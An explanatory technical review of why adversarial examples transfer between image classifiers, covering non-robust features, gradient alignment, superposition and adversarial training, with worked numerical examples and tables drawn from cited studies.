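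Attacks don't always work by reversing features, either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit non-robust features from attacks that exploit sharpness in the loss landscape, where a tiny change to the input raises the loss steeply. It measures how much an attack uses data features by how well the attack transfers to copies of the model trained from different random starting weights. This is a sensible way to sort attacks if the account is right, but it can't test the account because it assumes that transferable attacks work through features.

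Whether robust models avoid non-robust features is a matter of degree. Ilyas and colleagues worked out a simple case with two classes whose members follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with opposite means and the same variances. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class means divided by the variance. It therefore puts heavy weight on directions along which the data barely vary, and these are the easiest to reverse. Adversarial training leaves the means unchanged but produces a classifier that treats each variance s as if it were

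s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ is zero without an attacker and grows with the training budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, for example, a variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.137, which cuts the weight on that direction to roughly a fourteenth. A variance of 25 becomes 25.2, which changes almost nothing. The fragile direction loses most of its weight but never all of it. The theorem covers only small budgets and a slightly relaxed version of the training problem, but it suggests that a model trained against a weak attacker will still use some fairly fragile features.

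### A worked example

Tsipras and colleagues also devised an artificial task that makes the argument easy to calculate. The label y is −1 or +1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the many weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting y, but the average of hundreds predicts it very accurately.

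An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 1 − δ accuracy on clean data has at most δp/(1 − p) accuracy under this attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can't exceed 19% under attack. They also show that adversarially training a standard type of linear classifier gives 95% accuracy both on clean data and under any attack with a budget below 1.

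They point out that this would explain transfer. Every standard classifier trained on such data uses the weak features, so pushing all of those features towards −y will fool them all. This argument assumes that the classifiers use the same weak features, so the version below lets the overlap vary. Its numbers are illustrative, and the resulting percentages are calculated from them, not taken from the paper.

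Let η = 0.1 and p = 0.95. A single weak feature then has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. Models A and B each average 500 weak features and predict the sign of the average. They share a fraction o of their features.

Before any attack, B's average has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.0447. The mean is 2.236 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so B is right 98.7% of the time. Now the attacker runs PGD on A with ε = 0.2. Features that A doesn't use have a gradient of zero, and PGD leaves them alone. Each feature that A does use moves by 0.2 towards the wrong label. B's average therefore moves by 0.2 times o, and its accuracy becomes

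Φ( (0.1 − 0.2o) / 0.0447 ) = Φ( 2.236 × (1 − 2o) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Share of features in common (o) | B's accuracy after the attack on A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.25 | 86.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.2% |
| 1 | 1.3% |

The attack ruins A's accuracy in every row, but its effect on B ranges from nothing to near-total failure. The change is steepest in the middle, where raising the overlap from a quarter to three quarters cuts B's accuracy from 87% to 13%. Two experiments on pairs of models with moderately different overlaps could therefore show very different amounts of transfer.

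A larger budget can make up for a small overlap. With a quarter of the features in common, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts B's accuracy from 86.8% to 1.3%, the same as with full overlap at ε = 0.2. Some image studies use a budget of 4/255 and others 16/255, which is also a fourfold difference. Real networks aren't simple averages, but a similar effect could lead one study to find strong transfer and another hardly any, even if the models shared features to the same extent.

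Model C uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate. A's attack doesn't change that accuracy at any budget, because A's gradient on the strong feature is zero. However, relying on that feature alone makes C's clean accuracy 3.7 points lower than B's.

If C is the surrogate, the attack changes only the strong feature. That feature is always −1 or +1, so a budget below 1 can't change its sign. At ε = 1.2, the attack moves a correct value of y to −0.2y and an incorrect value of −y to −2.2y. Any other model that uses only the strong feature then gets every input wrong. B keeps its 98.7% accuracy because it doesn't use the strong feature.

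Real classifiers probably fall between these extremes, so the example also includes a mixed model, which adds 0.05 times the strong feature to A's average of weak features. The table gives each target's accuracy, with B now using the same weak features as A. When C or the mixed model is both surrogate and target, the figure is for a direct attack, which is equivalent to an attack on an identical copy.

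| Surrogate | ε | B | C | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 98.7% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| A | 0.2 | 1.3% | 95.0% | 12.5% |
| A | 1.2 | 0.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| C | 1.2 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| C | 4 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Mixed model | 0.2 | 1.3% | 95.0% | 8.5% |
| Mixed model | 1.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In each case, the attack moves the target's score by the budget multiplied by the target's total weight on the features the surrogate uses. For the mixed model, that weight is 1 when A is the surrogate and 0.05 when C is. An attack from C therefore needs twenty times the budget of an attack from A to move the score as far, so ε = 4 from C and ε = 0.2 from A both leave the mixed model at 12.5%. Whether an attack transfers depends on this product, not on the overlap or the budget alone.

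At ε = 0.2, no attack can fool C, so its resistance to transfer is just part of its general robustness. At ε = 1.2, a direct attack cuts C's accuracy to zero but an attack from A has no effect, so general robustness can't explain the resistance.

Even that result depends on A giving the strong feature no weight. PGD under an L∞ budget moves every feature the surrogate uses by the full ε, however small its weight. The mixed model gives the strong feature some weight, and attacks made on it at ε = 1.2 defeat C completely. A standard model trained on this data would normally use the strong feature too, since it predicts the label. So we can safely expect a robust target to resist attacks from standard surrogates only at budgets it can mostly withstand anyway. At larger budgets, its resistance depends on how much the surrogate's attack disturbs robust features.

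Features in real networks also don't divide neatly into strong and weak. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. In its main test, a classifier trained on images in which only non-robust features were useful scored well above chance on images in which only robust features were useful, which shouldn't happen if the two kinds of feature are unrelated. If they overlap, an attack on a standard surrogate will also disturb some of the patterns a robust model uses, so the robust model should resist the attack strongly but not perfectly.

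The case with C as surrogate has a rough counterpart in real classifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that ordinary PGD transfers better among adversarially trained models than outside that group, even across architectures. In the same tests, transfer between standard models was weak. This counts against the conclusion about shared features, unless those models had little overlap or the perturbation budget was small.

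### The test on five architectures

Nobody can count the features that two deep networks share, so Ilyas and colleagues measured the overlap indirectly. They used the fixed set of relabelled images, whose perturbations came from a standard ResNet-50. An architecture that learns a lot from this set must be good at learning the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 uses. If shared features cause transfer, attacks built on the ResNet-50 should also fool ordinary networks with that architecture more often.

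They trained five architectures (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and a second ResNet-50) on the relabelled set and measured accuracy on the original test images. They then measured how often the first ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled networks with the same five architectures and standard training. Test accuracy ranged from about 25% to 50%, and transfer rates from about 60% to 100%. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled set were also more vulnerable to transfer, as the account predicts.

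At Preetum Nakkiran's suggestion, an appendix repeats the comparison with targeted attacks, which succeed only when the second network gives the label the attacker chose. The pattern was the same. This test is stricter because a perturbation could make a network misclassify an image without containing any features of the chosen class. It also removes most of the bias from ordinary mistakes.

Still, five points can show only a correlation, which has other plausible explanations. One of the five architectures is the surrogate's own, and ResNet-18 belongs to the same family. A network built like the surrogate might both learn more from its perturbations and share more of its quirks, so similar design could explain both results. An architecture might also score higher on the relabelled set because it learns better from any data. Or, as in Wallace's distillation reading, the scores on that set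 might measure how well each architecture copies the ResNet-50's behaviour, whatever that behaviour consists of. All the targets had standard training, so the experiment provides evidence only about the conclusion that models share features, not about the resistance of robust models.

Nakkiran provided stronger evidence by changing the attack while keeping the architecture the same. He attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a modified version of PGD. Each step raised that network's confidence in a chosen wrong label while keeping ten other ResNet-18s confident in the correct one. This should remove from the perturbation anything that networks generally respond to and leave only what fools the attacked network.

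With an L∞ budget of 8/255, ordinary targeted PGD fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time and produced the chosen label in a newly trained ResNet-18 52.1% of the time. The modified attack fooled the surrogate 98.6% of the time but transferred only 0.8% of the time. The new network wasn't one of the ten used to build the modified attack.

Nakkiran then used each attack to make a fixed set of relabelled images and trained a new network on each set. The network trained on the ordinary PGD images scored 23.7% on the true labels of the test images. The one trained on the modified attack's images scored 2.5% and agreed with the shifted labels 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content of the pictures instead. The same thing happened with L2 attacks, where the score on the true labels fell from 33.2% to 2.8%. Engstrom and colleagues added this result to their chart of the five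 architectures and found it lay close to the trend.

Removing the part of a perturbation that transfers also removed the part that teaches a new network to classify real images, as one would expect if both are the same non-robust features. This result doesn't explain why separately trained networks respond to the same features, but it does show that attacks needn't reverse shared features, since the modified attack fooled its surrogate nearly every time without doing so. The premise about how attacks work therefore covers only the perturbations that ordinary PGD tends to find, not every perturbation that would fool a standard model.

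## Other explanations of transfer

Nakkiran built a modified attack that can fool a network without reversing shared features, so some attacks might also transfer without reversing them. One alternative explanation, based only on gradients, is that an attack transfers when the same small change raises both models' losses. Another starts from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, causing the features to interfere with one another. Some researchers also treat adversarial examples as bugs, flaws in a particular trained network. That view mainly explains why some attacks don't transfer.

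### Gradient alignment

Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation δ on a surrogate and applies it to a target. Let g be the target's input gradient at the image x, and ĝ the surrogate's. If δ is small, the target's loss is close to linear and rises by

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g · δ

This inner product multiplies the change in each pixel value by the target's gradient for that value and adds up the results. The attacker can't see g. Under an L2 budget, the natural choice is to spend the whole budget along the surrogate's gradient, so that δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖. The target's loss then rises by about

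ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a direct attack the gradients are identical, cos θ is 1, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. Under an L∞ budget the attacker uses δ = ε · sign(ĝ), and the rise is ε times the sum of gᵢ · sign(ĝᵢ) over all pixel values.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result and proposed cos θ as a measure of how well two models' gradients align. If the cosine is 0.2, a transfer attack needs five times the budget of a direct attack to raise the loss by the same amount. This alignment is still much better than chance, since two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine of about 0.018, which would require about 55 times the budget.

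They tested the measure on models that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker never queried the target. The models were support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). They trained a complex and a simple version of each kind. For most kinds, the simple version had stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

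The cosine similarity between two models' gradients predicted transfer well. When it was higher, the perturbation computed on the surrogate was more similar to the one computed on the target, and the transfer attack came closer to doing as much damage as a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant.

Gradient size also mattered within each kind of model, where the simple version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. It didn't reliably predict vulnerability across kinds, since the complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable. Simple models were also better surrogates on average, partly because their losses vary less from one training sample to another.

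Demontis and colleagues found the same patterns in Android malware. They described each app by 5,000 yes-or-no properties, such as the permissions it requests, and let the attacker add up to 30 properties to a malicious app but not remove any. Attacks again transferred more successfully when the models' gradients were better aligned, so the relationship isn't limited to photographs.

The formula implies that a transfer attack can't do more damage than a direct one, because a cosine can't exceed 1. Real loss functions are curved, though, and attacks computed on a smooth surrogate sometimes damage the target more than attacks computed on the target. This can happen under gradient masking, where a defence makes the target's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the model vulnerable.

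### What alignment leaves unexplained

In the worked example of two classifiers that each average 500 weak features, the cosine between their gradients is exactly o, the fraction of features they share, so gradient alignment and shared features aren't competing explanations there. In real networks, gradients might also align because the architectures are similar or for some other reason, and the formula would still hold. A high cosine is therefore a good reason to expect transfer, but it doesn't explain why both models are sensitive to the same changes.

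The formula separates alignment from the size of the target's gradient. Adversarial training might shrink that gradient without changing its direction. The robust model would then resist transfer attacks for the same reason it resists direct ones, and the explanation would not require non-robust features.

The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues suggest that this isn't enough. Their robust network lost far more accuracy to a direct PGD attack than to PGD examples made on a standard surrogate. If the two networks' gradients had pointed in similar directions, the transferred examples should have lowered accuracy much more. Accuracy is only a rough guide to loss, but the robust network's gradient probably differs from the surrogate's in direction as well as size.

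An attacker can also use directions other than the gradient. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated that adversarial examples span a subspace of about 25 dimensions, so an attacker has about 25 independent directions to combine. They argue that larger subspaces are more likely to intersect between models, which helps explain how an attack can transfer when the two models' gradients aren't closely aligned. But the size of the subspaces can't fully explain transfer. Even in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST digits, two randomly oriented 25-dimensional subspaces would almost certainly have no direction in common, so something must orient the models' subspaces similarly.

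### A bound on transfer

More recent theory drops the assumption that the loss is linear. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat the target as a random draw from a population of possible targets and the surrogates as draws from another population. They define an attack's risk as how badly it fails, so the attacker wants a low number. The risk on targets, R_T, is then the risk on surrogates, R_S, plus a transfer gap:

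R_T = R_S + (R_T − R_S)

Bounding each part separately gives

R_T ≤ R̂_S + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + confidence term

- R̂_S is the attack's average failure on the surrogates the attacker actually has.
- Sharpness is how much that failure can grow if the adversarial image moves slightly.
- D measures how differently the two populations respond to adversarial images, counting only images whose risk on the surrogates is at most r.
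- The constants c₁ and c₂ trade the discrepancy D against r.
- The confidence term allows for the limited number of surrogates.

In the simplest version, where the loss runs from 0 to 1, D is the largest gap between average failure on targets and average failure on surrogates, over all images that fool the surrogates well enough. The bound on the transfer gap is then nearly circular, because it amounts to saying that one attack's gap can't exceed the largest gap for any such attack. Other versions of D allow a more useful trade-off between the terms, but they don't explain why D should be small for real networks.

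Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't compute the terms involving the target, because the target models are unavailable. The guarantee is also loose when there are few surrogates. With ten, at 95% confidence, the confidence term is at least 0.54, on a scale where 1 means certain failure.

They use the bound mainly to guide the design of attacks, and it seems to work for that. It implies that an attacker should use varied surrogates and adversarial images that still fool those surrogates after small further changes. They report that an attack designed this way outperformed 23 earlier ones. This is evidence about what helps an attacker, and it is compatible with almost any account of what the models have in common.

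### Adversarial examples as bugs

Nakkiran explains his modified attack with the example of a dog that an attacker wants a network to call a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the gradient will tend to make the picture bluer, and other networks will also take the blue as evidence of a plane. The gradient has another component that looks random and affects only the attacked network. Ordinary PGD follows both components. The modified attack tries to follow only the random-looking one, by minimising

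L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the attacked network, t is the label the attacker wants, y is the correct label, and the fᵢ are the ten other networks that the attacker tries not to fool.

The modified attack avoided transfer about as well with an L2 budget of 2.5 as with an L∞ budget. Under the L2 budget, both it and ordinary PGD fooled the attacked network on more than 99% of images, but ordinary PGD produced the chosen label in a new network 82.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the modified attack. Such bugs are evidently easy to find around almost any image, at least at these fairly large budgets.

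Nakkiran also made a dataset with no non-robust features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1. Ten per cent of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. His intuition is that memorising the wrong labels forces a network to change its answers very sharply.

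Bugs like these might transfer between networks that memorise the same wrong labels, though the experiment with black and white squares didn't test this. They are a poor explanation for transfer between the classifiers that Demontis and colleagues trained to tell eights from nines, because the surrogate and the target shared no training images.

### The reply, and a disputed definition

In a reply defending the non-robust-features account, Engstrom and colleagues accept all of this, since they had claimed only that some adversarial examples reverse useful features. They call the squares a neat demonstration of vulnerability caused by overfitting, and point out that standard networks trained on them don't become vulnerable without label noise or overfitting.

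They also argue that the counterexample strengthens the link between features and transfer, because new networks trained on the perturbations that didn't transfer also learned almost nothing about the true labels. This is a fair argument, but the modified attack partly guarantees the result by removing whatever another ResNet-18 would readily associate with the wrong label. The experiment links transfer to what similar networks can learn, but it is weaker evidence about networks with very different designs.

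Another part of the reply is weaker. Engstrom and colleagues point out that networks trained on their fixed set of wrong labels agreed more with the true labels than with the shifted ones. They argue that if PGD added only faint traces of non-robust features, the networks would have relied more on the visible content and agreed more with the shifted labels. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD, this did happen under his L∞ budget, where agreement was 40.4% with the shifted labels and 23.7% with the true ones. Under his L2 budget, agreement was higher with the true labels, at 33.2% against 27.3%. Networks can learn non-robust features in all these cases, but whether they rely on them more than on visible content depends on the details of the attack.

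The two sides also disagree about what a non-robust feature is. Nakkiran calls the definition by Ilyas and colleagues vacuous, because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart with the same output on all real data. A change to the input that is too small to matter for the robust feature can reverse the counterpart's output. On this view, the definition can't distinguish a fragile pattern in the data from a model's fragile use of a robust pattern.

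In the random forests tested by Demontis and colleagues, for example, one tree classified a digit as an eight if a particular pixel exceeded 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack changed the answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Eights and nines can differ greatly at such a pixel, with one class mostly black and the other mostly white, but the tree used this difference poorly by putting the threshold almost at black. "This pixel exceeds 0.002" is a useful non-robust feature under the definition by Ilyas and colleagues, though Nakkiran would presumably call it a bug.

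Attacks made on most of the other models fooled the forests at small budgets. A target can therefore be vulnerable to transferred attacks because it uses a pattern in a fragile way, even if the surrogate uses the same pattern more safely.

### Superposition and interference

Superposition researchers use "feature" in a different sense from Ilyas and colleagues. For them, a feature is a concept that a network represents as a direction in the space of its internal activations. If feature j has direction vⱼ (of length 1) and strength aⱼ, the activations are approximately the sum h = Σ aⱼvⱼ. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

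vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the sum is zero and the reading is exact. But a space with m dimensions can hold only m such directions. A network that stores more than m features must let some directions overlap, and each active feature then slightly disturbs the readings of the features it overlaps with. The disturbance is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2. Changing the target feature directly moves its reading by 0.2, but changing 100 others that each overlap with it by 0.05 moves it by another 1.0.

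*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) tested this idea on an artificial task. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions with a matrix Wₑ, then scores each class c by projecting the result onto a direction w_c. When m is smaller than k, the class directions must overlap.

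To change the answer from class s to class t, the attacker wants to raise the score of t relative to that of s. A perturbation δ changes this difference by (w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is therefore proportional to

Wₑᵀ (w_t − w_s)

This vector has an entry for every input. If the class directions overlap, the attack also changes inputs that are evidence for unrelated classes. PGD found perturbations very close to the predicted ones, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This is a weak test because the formula in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so PGD should find it with or without superposition.

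Their test of removing superposition is more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no successful adversarial examples. (The researchers could recompute the correct label after each attack, so they didn't count attacks that changed it by giving another class the most evidence.) With a two-dimensional bottleneck, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions and the same ratio of four classes per dimension, accuracy was 33.5%, so the absolute number of dimensions also matters.

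### When two models arrange features alike

Stevinson and colleagues prove that two of these networks have the same best attacks if one's internal directions are a rotation of the other's. The best attack depends only on the lengths of those directions and the angles between them, and rotation changes neither. The two networks' gradients then match exactly, so superposition can explain the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues measured.

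In a small example from the paper, two models each store three classes in a plane but arrange them differently. Classes 1 and 2 are at right angles in both. Model A places class 3 at 45 degrees to each, while model B places it at 45 degrees to class 1 and 135 degrees to class 2. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, 1 and 0 for A, and −1, 1 and −1.41 for B. The cosine between these attacks is 0.71, so an L2 attack computed on A is 71% as effective on B as one computed on B.

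The researchers then varied how the inputs were correlated. For each kind of data, they trained networks from ten random starting points. In the uncorrelated data, each input was active independently of the others. In the paired data, each class's inputs tended to be active together with those of one other class. In the globally correlated data, the classes formed a ring, and neighbouring classes tended to be active together.

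| Inputs | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity scores are correlations between two networks' sets of angles, for six classes in two dimensions. The proposed explanation is that training arranges features to reduce interference between those that are often active together. When features are strongly correlated, few arrangements do this well, so separately trained networks end up with nearly the same one.

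These transfer rates come only from the artificial task, and even there the result doesn't rule out shared features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. On the ring, evidence for one class also makes its neighbours more likely to be correct. The data with the most transfer therefore contain extra patterns that predict the label, and the networks might all have learned those patterns.

### Superposition in image classifiers

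For real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck just before the last layer of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the perturbation pushed the image towards each class with how strongly they would expect it to, given the overlaps between class directions in the last layer. They left out the original class and the class the attack reached, because the two values would match automatically for those classes.

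On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the profiles was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck, 0.59 with five dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. These correlations describe the structure of attacks on a single network and don't measure transfer. Part of the trend is also expected from the geometry, because a two-dimensional bottleneck leaves fewer ways to move from one class to another than a ten-dimensional one.

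The bottleneck is artificial, but similar effects appeared without one. When the researchers increased weight decay, a common form of regularisation, the number of dimensions that a CIFAR-10 transformer effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Networks trained from different starting points also arranged the classes similarly, such as placing cats near dogs. This similarity should make attacks transfer, but the researchers didn't measure transfer between the image classifiers.

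They claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. That may be superposition in a network with too few dimensions for its features, and something else in a network with more.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the training data, the network stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable to attack. At a given level of rarity, adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension, and in one comparison the average interference between features was about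 half that of the standard network.

If adversarial training also reduces superposition in real networks, that would explain why robust models resist transfer, because attacks would have less interference to exploit. Nobody can count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18s that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct each set of activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. More superposition should make this harder. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition.

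Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would reduce these errors, though they accept that a proxy may be incomplete. The non-robust-features account also predicts smaller errors. A network that has stopped using thousands of fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so it would have less superposition and be easier to reconstruct even if the interference had never made it vulnerable. Testing the cause would require changing superposition directly in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do.

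### Where the predictions differ

The accounts overlap a good deal, since data could contain fragile features that networks then store in superposition. But they predict different results in some experiments.

| Experiment | Shared non-robust features | Bugs in one network | Shared superposition geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new network on adversarial images with fixed wrong labels | It learns some of the true labels | It learns the shifted labels | It learns true labels only if the interfering features also predict them |
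| Remove label noise and overfitting | Attacks still work and transfer | Attacks caused by overfitting disappear | Attacks still work and transfer |
| Give the network more dimensions for the same features | Little change | No clear prediction | Attacks become harder |
| Compare networks that use the same features but arrange them differently | Attacks transfer | No clear prediction | Attacks transfer poorly |

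Stevinson and colleagues' test on uncorrelated data comes close to the last of these experiments. All the networks solved the same task from the same inputs with high accuracy, yet only 5% of attacks transferred. At least in a linear network with limited room for its features, using the same information isn't enough for transfer if the networks store it differently.

In their image classifiers, by contrast, adding dimensions did little to improve robustness. Widening the CIFAR-10 bottleneck from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the attack defeated a larger share of the images that the network had classified correctly. The researchers argue from these figures that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The figures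 also show that overlap in the last layer isn't the main source of vulnerability in these networks, though superposition in earlier layers could be.

A cleaner test would be to measure how well attacks transfer between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Stevinson and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It reached nearly 100% accuracy, and the arrangement of classes in the bottleneck varied randomly between runs. Attacks should transfer poorly between these runs if that arrangement controls transfer, but well if shared features do, because every run inherits its features from the same pretrained model.

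## Training methods that keep non-robust features out

If robust models resist transferred attacks because they don't use non-robust features, some training method must stop them from using those features. Adversarial training partly does this by penalising features that an attacker can reverse. Several other methods make attacks transfer poorly even though the model still uses non-robust features, so testing with transferred attacks alone can't show whether a model has stopped using them.

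### How adversarial training selects features

In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a feature helps in adversarial training only to the extent that it stays useful after the attacker's worst change. The two linear features described earlier both have a usefulness of 0.6 on clean images. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, usefulness falls to 0.5 for the sturdy feature (σ = 5) and to −1.4 for the fragile one (σ = 0.25). If the fragile feature were the only one available, any positive weight on it would lower the standard loss but raise the adversarial loss.

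With several features, the attacker has to divide one L2 budget among them. Suppose the two features lie along perpendicular directions, the sturdy one has a weight of 1 and the fragile one has a weight of t. The average score in favour of the correct label, under the worst attack, is

0.6 + 0.6t − 0.5 · √(0.04 + 16t²)

This is highest at t ≈ 0.016 rather than at zero. When t is very small, the attacker gains most by using nearly the whole budget on the robust feature, so the non-robust feature helps slightly and adds almost no risk.

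An L∞ budget works differently because the attacker can change every input value by the full amount. If each feature were a single input value, the score would be 0.6 + 0.6t − 0.5 · (0.2 + 4t). This score falls as soon as t rises above zero, so the best weight on the fragile feature would be exactly zero.

Which features count as fragile also depends on the training budget. At a budget of 0.1, the fragile feature still has a usefulness of 0.2, so adversarial training does not push the model to discard it. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can still reverse it.

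The norm also affects which features adversarial training removes. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move an image by an L2 distance of 1.74 along a pattern spread evenly over all 3,072 values, but by only 0.03 along a single value. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a move of 0.5 along either. At these budgets, L∞ training therefore penalises faint, widespread patterns much more heavily than L2 training does, and penalises patterns confined to a few pixels less heavily. Either method removes non-robust features only for the norm and budget used in training.

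In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a group of eight small networks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Under direct attack, the group's accuracy was 48.9% at a budget of 0.03 but fell to 9.6% at 0.07, which is beyond the training budget.

### The Gaussian case

Ilyas and colleagues' theorem about two Gaussian classes describes this partial removal exactly. As explained earlier, adversarial training with a small L2 budget ε replaces the variance s in each direction with s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4). When ε is very small, 1/λ grows like √ε, up to constant factors.

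In this formula, the attacker makes each example less typical of its class by pushing it away from the class mean, and the learner then estimates the variance from the attacked examples. With λ = 10, the attack multiplies an example's distance from the mean by 3.7 along a direction with variance 0.01, but by only 1.09 along a direction with variance 1. The learner's variance estimate therefore grows much more along the first direction than along the second, where it hardly changes.

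The classifier's sensitivity to a direction is the class mean divided by the learned variance. If the class mean is the same in both directions, standard training makes the classifier 100 times as sensitive to the narrow direction as to the wide one. At λ = 10, the learned variances are about 0.137 and 1.19, so the classifier is about 8.7 times as sensitive to the narrow direction.

| 1/λ | Learned variance, narrow direction | Learned variance, wide direction | Ratio of sensitivities |
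|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.02 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 1.19 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.62 | 2.4 |

Because the theorem covers only small budgets, the last row may be outside its range. The ratio approaches 1 as 1/λ grows.

The classifier still depends quite heavily on the fragile direction at a ratio of 8.7. Suppose each class mean is 0.2 from the midpoint in both directions. With standard training, an L2 change of 0.202 can move an example at its class mean across the decision boundary. At λ = 10, the attacker needs a change of 0.222, only a tenth more, and the best attack still runs almost entirely along the fragile direction. Clean accuracy falls from 97.8% to 92.8%. Weighting both directions equally would raise the required change to 0.283 but cut clean accuracy to about 65%.

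Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is best seen as imposing a prior, in which the trainer's choice of norm and budget determines which features the model prefers. They also point out that the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, and describe another pair of distributions for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate and fragile one.

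### Filtered data and the cost in accuracy

Standard training on the robustified dataset also reduces a network's use of non-robust features, but much less effectively than adversarial training. The filter removes features from the images once, before training starts, and the new network's loss doesn't penalise fragile behaviour. The network can still learn any fragile pattern that survived the filter, or use a robust pattern in a fragile way, as a decision tree does when it sets a pixel threshold almost at black. Adversarial training attacks the current network at every step, so it also penalises weaknesses that appear during training.

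Both approaches reduce clean accuracy. For adversarial training, *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared undefended networks with the most robust models of the same architecture on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. The robust models' clean accuracy was 85.3% versus 96.3% on CIFAR-10, 68.8% versus 81.5% on CIFAR-100, and 63.0% versus 80.4% on ImageNet. These figures are for fixed, medium-sized architectures in 2023, and they don't settle how much accuracy larger networks or more training data could recover. Size does seem to matter, since adversarial training cut clean accuracy by about 15 points or more in Yang and colleagues' experiments with groups of very small networks.

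This drawback is the main reason to look for a less demanding defence that only stops transferred attacks. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret might accept a model that fails under direct attack, as long as it resists attacks built on other models.

### Gradient masking in single-step training

The first attempts to bring adversarial training to ImageNet saved computation by replacing PGD with a single-step attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can minimize the single-step objective without becoming robust. Its loss can instead curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient step goes in a poor direction and misses harmful changes within the budget. The single-step attack fails against both this network and a robust one, so the training objective can't distinguish them.

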